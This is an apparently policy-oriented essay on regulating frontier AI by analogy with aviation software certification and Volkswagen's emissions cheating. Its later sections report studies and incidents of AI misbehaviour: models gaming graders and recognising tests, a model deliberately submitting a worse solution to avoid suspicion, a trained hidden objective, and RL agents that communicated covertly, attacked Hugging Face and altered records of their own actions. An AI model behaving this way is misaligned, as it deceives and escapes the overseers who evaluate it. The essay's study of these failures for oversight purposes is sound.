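An automated attacker can run the tens of thousands of tests needed to detect a small rise in a 5% failure rate. Aviation regulators face a harder problem, because the worst software failures are supposed to happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. No test programme could confirm that, so regulators judge software largely by how engineers developed it. They have also had to find ways to accept new development methods, and have so far struggled to do this for machine learning.

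### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a program fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

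p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3/n. A hundred trials without a failure therefore support a limit of 3%. A limit of one in a million requires three million trials without a failure, which is why the sterility example needed three million vials. A single failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

To show that a program fails no more than once in a billion flight-hours, a tester needs three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous testing, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running at once. The tests must also resemble real use, and the program must stay the same throughout, so strictly speaking the count starts again whenever engineers fix a bug.

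Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), looked for ways around the limits of testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They first considered extrapolating from how much each bug fix reduced the chance of failure. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

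Speeding up tests helps only when a system receives inputs rarely in normal use. If a program received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could expect to finish in 16 days. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second and has little spare capacity, so testers can't feed it inputs much faster than it receives them in flight.

Backup programs can add less safety than expected, because their failures may not be independent. Suppose three teams each write a version of the software, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out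 that testing may not reveal this. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failures. Developer B has a similar problem, because its model and filter come from the same teacher.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that someone who starts with no strong opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it roughly an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To be confident about a billion hours after such a short test, an engineer would have to have been nearly that confident beforehand, based on other evidence such as knowledge of how the team designed and checked the program. They found that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to justify claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours for complex software.

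Aviation had already stopped requiring a failure rate for software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the current standard, which gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Regulators still set numerical targets for hardware failures, but for software they set requirements for how it is developed.

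### How DO-178C works

The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European equivalent is ED-12C, according to EUROCAE's *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards*. Aviation regulators accept compliance with the standard as one way to get software approved.

Engineers first ask what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed, then assign the software a level based on the answer. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. Lynx, which sells aircraft software, counts 71 objectives, all of which apply at the highest level.

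| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every statement, decision and condition |
| **B** | Hazardous, with serious injuries or a few deaths | 69 | 18 | Every statement and decision |
| **C** | Major, with a much heavier workload for the crew or some injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
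| **D** | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| **E** | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but level A has 12 more that need an independent check. The check must be done by someone other than the author, who can work for the same company.

Many of the objectives concern traceability. The developer writes high-level requirements for the software, breaks them down into detailed ones, and writes code to meet those. An inspector must be able to trace any requirement to its code and tests, and any piece of code to the requirement that justifies it. The developer must explain any code that has no corresponding requirement.

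Engineers write their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the pilot has pulled a lever and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is compressed. At level C, one test that runs the code is enough. Level B needs two, one in which the program allows reverse thrust and one in which it refuses. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes four tests:

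1. Lever pulled, wheels spinning, gear not compressed: allowed.
2. The same, but with the lever released: refused.
3. Lever pulled, wheels still, gear not compressed: refused.
4. The same as the third, but with the gear compressed: allowed.

Trying every combination would take only eight tests here, but a decision with 20 conditions would take more than a million, while the level A rule can require as few as 21. If the tests never run some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

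### How new methods get accepted

DO-178C is a process-based standard, but most of its objectives state what a step must achieve and leave the technique to the developer. For example, code must comply with its requirements, but the developer can choose the programming language.

Some techniques don't fit the ordinary objectives, so RTCA published supplements to the standard. They cover object-oriented programming, software generated from models, and formal methods, in which mathematical proof can replace some tests. A separate document covers the tools that engineers use to write or check code. A developer using another technique can propose an alternative means of compliance and explain to the regulator how it would meet the same objectives.

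This arrangement suits a regulator that wants to be technique-neutral, but it still favors companies that use familiar methods. They can follow the published text, while a company with a new method first has to persuade the regulator that it works. The previous version of the standard dates from 1992, so developers also waited 19 years for the supplements, which cover methods that many of them already used. Frontier developers have changed their main training methods several times in less than half that period.

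### Does the process make software safer?

Airliners are very safe, probably in part because of their software standards, but it is hard to say how much the standards contribute. Pilot training, maintenance and aircraft design improved over the same decades, and no airline flies comparable aircraft with software written without a standard. Flight records, like tests, take a long time to confirm a very low failure rate. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would need 60 years without a failure to confirm a rate of one per billion hours.

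There is little compelling direct evidence that DO-178C's objectives work, and none of them measures how safe the software is. They cover things an assessor can check, such as whether someone reviewed the requirements. Lynx reports that critics call this "safety by checklist", and adds that the standard has little guidance on how to write good requirements.

Hawkins and colleagues compared this approach with assurance cases, which are much like safety cases, by working through both for the software in an aircraft's wheel brakes. They concluded that the two complement each other, since prescribed steps produce useful evidence and an assurance case explains why that evidence supports a claim about safety. But they compared only the reasoning, on one example, so their study can't show which approach prevents more accidents.

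The failures that do occur suggest that DO-178C is better at catching code that departs from its requirements than at catching requirements that are wrong. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched nose-down, injuring more than 100 people, after its flight-control software mishandled false data from a sensor. Investigators blamed a limitation in the algorithm's design that the developer's tests and reviews had missed.

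### The Boeing 737 MAX

The same weakness, combined with poor oversight, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing had added a function, MCAS, to the 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down in some conditions. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The code appears to have met its requirements, which allowed one faulty sensor to trigger MCAS repeatedly.

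Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. In the accidents, the crews had to deal with all of them at once. Under a system like DO-178C, such a mistake affects the rest of the certification, because the severity rating determines how much checking everything else gets.

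The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Delegation is normal in aviation, partly because manufacturers know their designs better than officials do. But an international panel of regulators found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. During development, Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The certification documents didn't fully reflect those changes. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

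In 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating the safety assessment of a critical new design feature until its own staff have checked the assumptions about how people will respond to it. A regulator of frontier AI could adopt the same rule, letting developers and hired auditors run most of the tests but checking for itself the few assumptions on which the conclusion depends, such as the assumption that a test environment is cut off from the internet.

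### Three properties that every method must show

In December 2015 the FAA brought together specialists to see whether the long lists of objectives could be boiled down to something shorter. They arrived at three "Overarching Properties", which Holloway (2019), of NASA, explains in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*:

- **Intent.** The written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what the people concerned need. Those needs include anything that regulations or the safety assessment require.
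- **Correctness.** The product does what the description says, under foreseeable operating conditions, both normal and abnormal.
- **Innocuity.** Any part of the product that the description doesn't require has no unacceptable impact on safety.

MCAS lacked intent. It may well have had correctness in a narrow sense, since it followed its written description.

None of the three properties refers to a programming language, a test method or even software, so they are about as neutral as a standard can be. But regulators still can't ignore how a company works. Holloway imagines an oracle that always answers truthfully when asked whether a product has each property. A regulator with that oracle wouldn't need to know how the company built the product. Without one, nobody can be certain, so Holloway concludes that regulators will still need insight into development, though perhaps of a different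 kind.

The group spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for judging whether a product had the Overarching Properties. Case studies exposed flaws in the criteria, so the group turned to explicit arguments instead. As a result, Daw and Holloway explain in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, the applicant must propose and justify the objectives, as well as negotiate the means of meeting them. Under an ordinary standard, the applicant and the regulator agree on the objectives and negotiate only the means.

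Engineers have tried this on machine learning. In one case study, a neural network monitored battery health in an aircraft's power supply. The researchers could show innocuity, but couldn't fully show intent or correctness because they weren't sure the data represented real use. In another, a neural network approximated a table of collision-avoidance instructions that engineers had already validated, so the researchers could combine mathematical proof with a safety net that operated during flight.

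These results are mostly useful for identifying which part of an argument is missing. They don't show that the approach makes aircraft safer, and Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient. His paper is also not official FAA guidance.

### Aviation's unfinished standards for machine learning

Machine learning makes it hard to trace code back to requirements. In a September paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says that a learned system's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by breaking down requirements. It also says that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

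EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which adds objectives for data and training to those for ordinary software. Under EASA's guidance from March 2024, developers define the conditions in which the system will operate. For a camera that recognises runways, these might include the weather, the time of day and the types of runway. Developers then show that their data cover those conditions and that the trained model performs well on examples it hasn't seen. This approach is process-based, but without it a high test score would be hard to interpret, because a camera tested on 100,000 pictures taken in sunshine might still fail in fog.

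In June 2026, EASA published a proposed new version that adds reinforcement learning and systems that work with little or no human supervision (EASA, 2026). EASA is also working on a formal rule. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on the first proposal closed in March and that EASA had not responded as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

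Industry is writing its own standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, through a joint committee formed in 2019. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

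Seven years is a long time to spend on a standard for systems that are mostly much narrower than a chatbot. Aviation can wait because aircraft fly well without machine learning and a manufacturer can't sell the new system until regulators approve it. Frontier AI companies release their models before regulators approve them, so a regulator that waited for a complete standard would leave the companies unregulated in the meantime.

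### What carries over to frontier models

Frontier models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because developers can run thousands of identical copies at once. OpenAI's study of simulated deployment used about 1.3 million conversations. If a type of misbehaviour had never appeared in a sample that large, OpenAI could have been 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than about 2.3 in a million similar conversations. At that rate, there could still be about 230 cases a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. The bound also would not hold for attackers, who deliberately choose unusual inputs.

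Traceability is much harder to apply to AI models. An inspector can't trace an individual weight to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise doesn't help either, because a single prompt can use a large share of a model's weights without showing how the model would respond to a different prompt.

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are the closest things to a specification, but neither is complete by an aircraft engineer's standards, because both rely on the model's judgement in situations nobody foresaw. A developer could still do a looser form of tracing by linking each important principle to the training examples and graders that teach it and to the tests that check it. The developer could then find principles with no tests and graders that reward something the principles forbid.

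Several other practices transfer more easily. Developers can keep exact records of every version, have someone other than the author check important work, and check more carefully where a failure would be worse. EASA's approach to tools may be especially useful. It suggests that a tool may need no approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but that otherwise the scrutiny should match the risk. The AI graders used in reinforcement learning are tools too. People can't check millions of their scores, so the developer should have to show that the grader itself is reliable.

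The ordinary software around a model is the easiest part to certify. The programs that control an agent's network access and permissions have requirements and readable code, so a regulator could hold them to a standard close to DO-178C, whatever the developer's training method. Such a standard would have been relevant to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity for Developers A and B

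Suppose Developers A and B each sell an agent that repairs software on a customer's servers. The safety assessment concludes that the agent must change only the project it has been given, must not contact outside systems or extend its own permissions, and must stop when told to.

To show intent, both developers write these rules down and have customers and security experts look for gaps. A already trains its model on written principles but still needs the specific rules, because a principle such as "respect the limits that users set" is too vague to test. B has relied on its graders to define good behaviour. It can write the same rules without changing its training method, but must then consider whether its graders agree with them.

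That question matters for correctness. Suppose an independent reviewer samples 500 of B's training tasks and finds 20 in which the grader gave full marks to a repair that broke a rule, perhaps by downloading code from an outside system. In those tasks, training rewards behavior that B's specification forbids, and B should fix the graders before relying on any test results. A needs a different check, because its model may follow the principles in conversation but neglect them during a long repair job.

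Both developers also take the same test of 30,000 repair tasks, some with malicious instructions hidden in the code. If neither agent breaks a rule, the rate for each is at most one in 10,000 under those conditions. A customer that runs 200,000 tasks a month could still see 20 violations. At $2 a task, the test costs $60,000. A pays this once a year, but B would pay about $1 million a year if it repeated the whole test for every update, so the properties alone don't make the burden equal.

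Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because almost everything a frontier model can do is unnecessary for repairing software. A's model learned a lot of chemistry and hacking from its pretraining data, and B's may have learned it from the teacher. Neither developer can list all of these abilities or remove them, but both can limit what the agent can reach by using separate software to block outside connections and permission changes. The argument for those limits is nearly the same for both developers, provided the safety assessment considers an agent that actively tries to get past them. The argument would not work for a public chatbot, where the answer itself can cause harm.

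## Can testing a finished model replace knowing how it was trained?

In the test of 30,000 repair tasks, neither Developer A's agent nor Developer B's broke a rule. That result is useful to customers only if the agents behave the same way outside the test. Supporters of outcome-based rules think a good enough test can establish this without any knowledge of how the agents were trained. Supporters of process-based rules doubt it, and they can cite a famous precedent from the car industry.

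### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators approved diesel cars based mainly on a laboratory test. A technician ran the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measured the exhaust. Manufacturers could design the engine however they liked if its emissions were below the limit. Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions* explains that some of Volkswagen's "clean diesel" engines couldn't meet the strict American limits without losing performance. The company therefore installed software that recognised the test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test.

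Volkswagen evaded emissions limits for seven years, according to The Regulatory Review. In 2014, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation exposed the problem by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, though both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and admitted the truth only when regulators refused to approve its next models.

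Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the judgment against Volkswagen at $14.7 billion and compare the case with an earlier one. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued the leading makers of heavy truck engines, which agreed to pay $83 million. Those engines also had to pass a laboratory test that measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, the engines passed, but after some time on the road their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix for responsiveness instead of low emissions. The EPA then added on-road requirements for trucks but kept relying mainly on laboratory tests for cars, which Volkswagen exploited about a decade later.

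Both sides of the AI debate can use this case. A test of results caught Volkswagen in the end, and the researchers who ran it never read the engine's code. But their test showed only that something was wrong. The company could offer innocent explanations for another year, which someone with access to the software could have ruled out much sooner. (American rules already required manufacturers to declare software like this. Volkswagen didn't, so a duty to disclose is weak protection against a company that is willing to lie.)

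AI is harder to test than a car in two ways. First, a language model processes everything the tester gives it and may pick up on small oddities, whereas a car can't detect a set of instruments in its boot. Second, Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat, but a model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending or knowing it, so even honest answers from the developer's staff wouldn't rule it out.

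### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't correct for it. Suppose A's agent recognises 80% of the repair tasks as tests and follows every rule in those. Only the other 6,000 tasks are evidence about ordinary use, so a clean record supports a limit of one violation in 2,000 tasks instead of one in 10,000. If the agent recognises 99% of them, only 300 tasks count and the limit is one in 100. The tester therefore needs some estimate of evaluation awareness to interpret a clean record.

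One way to estimate how often a model thinks about its grader is to read its reasoning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined two unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 on tasks designed to bring out this kind of thinking. The models reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so counting only explicit reasoning can miss some of this behavior.

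Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report from Anthropic's system cards that a monitor of this activity in Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. When researchers steered the model away from its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation was affecting what the model did. Awareness of a grader in training is probably related to recognising a safety test, though the two aren't quite the same.

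Outside testers mostly see the behaviour that training produces. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tried in the same agent set-up. Scores alone can be misleadingly high or low. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

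Knowing the pipeline matters here because only the developer can sample episodes from its own RL training. An outsider testing the finished model could not have produced the 5% figure. Another company's percentage would likely differ, because its tasks, graders and monitor would be different. But a capable model trained on many graded tasks will probably take the grader into account sometimes, whichever company trains it.

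### A search for a hidden objective

An experiment at Anthropic tested more directly how much outsiders gain from seeing how a model was trained. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective to score well with the reward models that rate answers in RLHF, even where those reward models were wrong. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of these errors and to conceal its objective. The model also exploited errors described only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just a set of specific behaviors.

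Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective using a mixture of interpretability (studying the model's internal activity), unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, much as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

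This is the best evidence that knowing the pipeline changes what an auditor can conclude, but it comes from one experiment with only one team in the weaker position, and that team may have been unlucky. The set-up also favoured searching the data, because the researchers had written the objective into the documents. If a model developed a similar objective through RL, an auditor would have no such documents to find.

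Deeper access should also help auditors of other developers, though how much it helps will vary. An auditor of Developer A could search nearly everything the model learned from. An auditor of Developer B could search B's RL tasks but not the data behind its teacher model, which would be the most likely source of an inherited objective.

### Siding with the grader

Marks and colleagues deliberately trained their objective into the model. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether ordinary RL produces something similar, which they call reward-seeking. This is hard to measure because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends.

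Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse this. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

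grader gap = (how often the style appears when the grader prefers it) − (how often it appears when users prefer it)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model may disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test. They made the two parties' preferences conflict because, in early trials with only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

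The researchers tested the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. The gap also rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in an open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat.

They then tested saved versions of o3 from a single RL run, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The results changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so RL hadn't simply made the model more responsive to everybody.

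Code style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

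An ordinary test would have caught the late version, which broke its promise about as often without any invented documents as it did in the 87% condition. But suppose the developer then trains the model with a grader that rewards honesty, and the rate falls to 9%. An ordinary test can't distinguish a model that has become more honest from one that has learned what the grader rewards, and the second might start breaking promises again where it predicts it won't be graded.

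Anyone who could fine-tune copies of the finished model could measure the gap without being told how the developer had trained it. But the researchers couldn't have connected the gap to RL without the saved versions, and the trend during RL is what gives a regulator reason to worry about the next, longer run.

The finding may not hold for other tasks or models. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and o3 is now an old model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after RL on checkable tasks, and did not find it. This was a project for a training course, so it is fairly weak evidence, and Olmo's RL may have been too light or too different to produce the effect. Still, a regulator shouldn't assume that every developer's RL has the same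 side effect. Outsiders could run this check only because Olmo's developer publishes so much about its pipeline.

### Why RL spreads some traits

If the effect depends on the pipeline, it matters which features of the pipeline cause it. Two groups have recently tried to identify them mathematically. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that RL can amplify a trait that nobody meant to reward, and that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, also describes how this happens.

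In a simplified version, each attempt at a task influences the next round of training in proportion to its score. Let p be the share of attempts that have some trait, such as reasoning about the grader. Let s₁ be the average score of attempts with the trait, s₀ the average score of those without it, and s the overall average. After one round, the share changes by

p × (1 − p) × (s₁ − s₀) ÷ s

Suppose 20% of attempts reason about the grader and earn 0.6 on average, while the rest earn 0.5. The overall average is 0.52, and one round of training raises the share that reason about the grader by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.52, or about 3 percentage points. If the scores stay the same, that share reaches about 61% after ten rounds, although no one decided to reward reasoning about the grader. A trait that lowers the score becomes less common in the same way. Real RL is messier, but Soubki and colleagues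 found that their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in the language models they trained.

In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause instead of arguing about it. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough.

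A trick for passing one kind of programming test gets no reward in a chemistry task, so only a small part of varied training reinforces it. Working out what the grader rewards can help with both tasks, so more of the training can reinforce it. This is a problem for developers because varied training is also a standard way to make a model generally useful.

These studies are entirely about the training pipeline, and testing the finished model couldn't replace them. A tester might find that two models reason about graders equally often today, but would need to know about their training tasks and graders to predict which one will do it more after another month of RL. The equations should apply to other developers much better than any particular measurement would. The van der Weij group checked its framework across several RL pipelines. The inputs differ between companies, above all how much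 extra score a model can get by thinking about its grader. If Developer B's graders are easy to fool and Developer A's are not, reasoning about graders will spread faster at B, even with the same amount of RL.

### What the agents who attacked Hugging Face were trying to do

The Hugging Face break-in was an extreme case of interest in the grader. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

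Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They soon worked out what the right answers would look like, and according to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the investigation, they had an all-purpose cheat within four hours. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had reached the answers, though OpenAI hadn't turned that check on. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and wrong, but most of those active at the time joined anyway.

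METR could identify this motive without knowing how OpenAI had trained the agents, because it had about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning. But the conclusion still depends on the training, because the transcripts would be much weaker evidence if OpenAI had rewarded innocent-looking reasoning. The investigators also noticed that agents expressed concern about the scorer seeing their actions, but not about it seeing their reasoning. One explanation they suggest is that OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, so the agents may have learned that nobody would grade it.

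METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators couldn't run the main model involved. Other developers therefore still don't know what caused it, which is the most important question for them. Any company that does a lot of RL with automated scorers could plausibly produce agents with the same motive, but the scale of the attack also depended on OpenAI's test and on a shared internal system. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, someone has to find out what in the training produced the motive.

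According to an OpenAI presentation that METR cites, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. A tester with a log of those episodes would have known what to look for, but one with only the finished models would have had to think of it independently.

METR found that agents in about 7% of the transcripts altered part of the record of their own actions. The examples it noticed were small trials, but more careful alterations would have been harder to spot. An outcome-based rule depends on an accurate record of the outcome, so the tester should keep that record somewhere the model can't reach.

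### How far better tests can go

Defenders of outcome-based rules can reply that all this shows the need for better tests. Regulators caught Volkswagen by measuring cars on the road, and AI testers could similarly run unannounced tests. A tester could open an ordinary account and mix test requests with everyday ones, or start from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI. This should work well for chatbots but is harder with agents, because a convincing imitation of a company's network is expensive to build and a careless tester could end up attacking a real one.

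Monitoring after release shows how a model behaves in real situations, but for severe harms it comes too late, as it did for the first patients who received contaminated heparin. It also misses models that a company uses only internally, like those behind the Hugging Face attack.

A third option is to test the company's internal versions of the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study by Højmark and colleagues, makes the case for checking models for reward-seeking during training, not only after deployment. Such tests needn't take much compute, since each of the study's fine-tuned copies trained on about 20 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what pretraining uses. This is still a test of results, but the tester has to know where RL and safety training begin and end to choose the right versions, so outcome-based regulation here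 comes close to process-based regulation.

Interpretability is potentially the strongest argument for relying on tests of the finished model. If a tester could reliably read a model's aims from its internal activity, the training history would matter much less. The Opus 4.8 monitor and the auditing game both show that such tools can find things that don't appear in a model's written output, but nobody knows how much they miss. As with any other monitor, a clean reading also means little if the developer trained the model against the tool, so the tester would still need to know whether that happened during training.

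Even with these improvements, tests alone can't yet show whether a model behaves well only because it expects to be evaluated. This limitation matters most for the rare, severe harms that frontier AI laws mainly address.

### The least a tester needs to know

After a serious incident, METR wants investigators to have very deep access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar episodes. METR would also like experiments in which the developer removes part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. That is reasonable after a break-in, but it would be excessive for every release. For routine testing, a tester could probably manage with five things from each developer:

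1. A description of the main kinds of RL task and grader, including what each grader could see and whether any of them scored the model's reasoning.
2. A statement of whether the developer used the tester's tasks, monitors or interpretability tools, or close copies of them, to train the model or to choose between versions.
3. Access to a few saved versions, including one from before RL and one from before any separate safety training, with permission to fine-tune copies.
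4. A dated log of cheating, escapes and tampering that the developer noticed during training, including problems it believes it has fixed.
5. A list of teacher models and outside sources of data, and a way for the tester to have searches run on the training data without taking a copy.

Knowing any of these items, except perhaps the list of teachers, would have changed what someone could conclude in the studies above. The list of teachers matters for inherited behaviour. The developer could keep its architecture, compute budget, exact mix of data and most of its code secret. It would have to share the five items in confidence, because they would reveal something about its methods.

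The same list requires different work from the two developers. A can describe its small amount of RL in a few pages, but its pretraining data takes longer to search. B has many more graders to describe and, as in its safety case, has to make up for what it can't say about its teacher.

Information about training could reveal problems that don't show in the two clean records on 30,000 repair tasks. If the second item shows that B trained on close copies of 12,000 of the tasks, the tester would discard those, and the remaining 18,000 would support a limit of about one violation in 6,000 instead of one in 10,000. If A's log shows that an earlier version behaved well only when it found a test file in the project, the tester would rerun the tasks without such files and might find that A's agent breaks a rule in 9 of 30,000.

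## Can one measure set the same limit for every developer?

Collecting saved model versions and training logs from every AI company would be too much work, so regulators need a way to decide which companies to ask. Some people also want a limit that no developer may cross until safety methods improve. Both purposes require a measure that means roughly the same thing for different developers. Current laws mostly use training compute. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed setting limits on pretraining loss, and Anthropic replied within two weeks with objections and alternatives.

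### Why legislators chose training compute

For pretraining, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction, and another four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with one trillion weights and 33 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 2×10^26 FLOP, the amount Developer A used. (In many recent models only some of the weights work on any one token, and only those count.)

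Much of the appeal of training compute as a measure is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute also correlates with capability and risk, is easy to quantify, and can be verified by outsiders. But they recommend it only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to a notification and some tests, and the results should help decide which safeguards the developer needs.

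The two training-compute thresholds in current laws reflect the models of 2023. When they were set, nobody had shown that models become dangerous at either one. A US executive order that October, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. No known model had used that much, so the order was aimed at the next generation. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was a little below outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute, so it covered the strongest models already on sale.

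### How developers end up below the line

Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The American state laws use that threshold to define a frontier model, so Anthropic apparently could have released most of its 2026 models without the transparency reports those laws require. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude models' compute have typically been too high. Outsiders evidently can't verify a developer's compute without access to its records or data centres, which weakens one of Heim and Koessler's arguments.

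Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, Developer A could match its current model next year with 6.7×10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold. In three years it would need only 7.4×10^24 FLOP, below the European one. Legislators could keep lowering the thresholds, but the lower thresholds would then cover weaker models from developers with less efficient methods.

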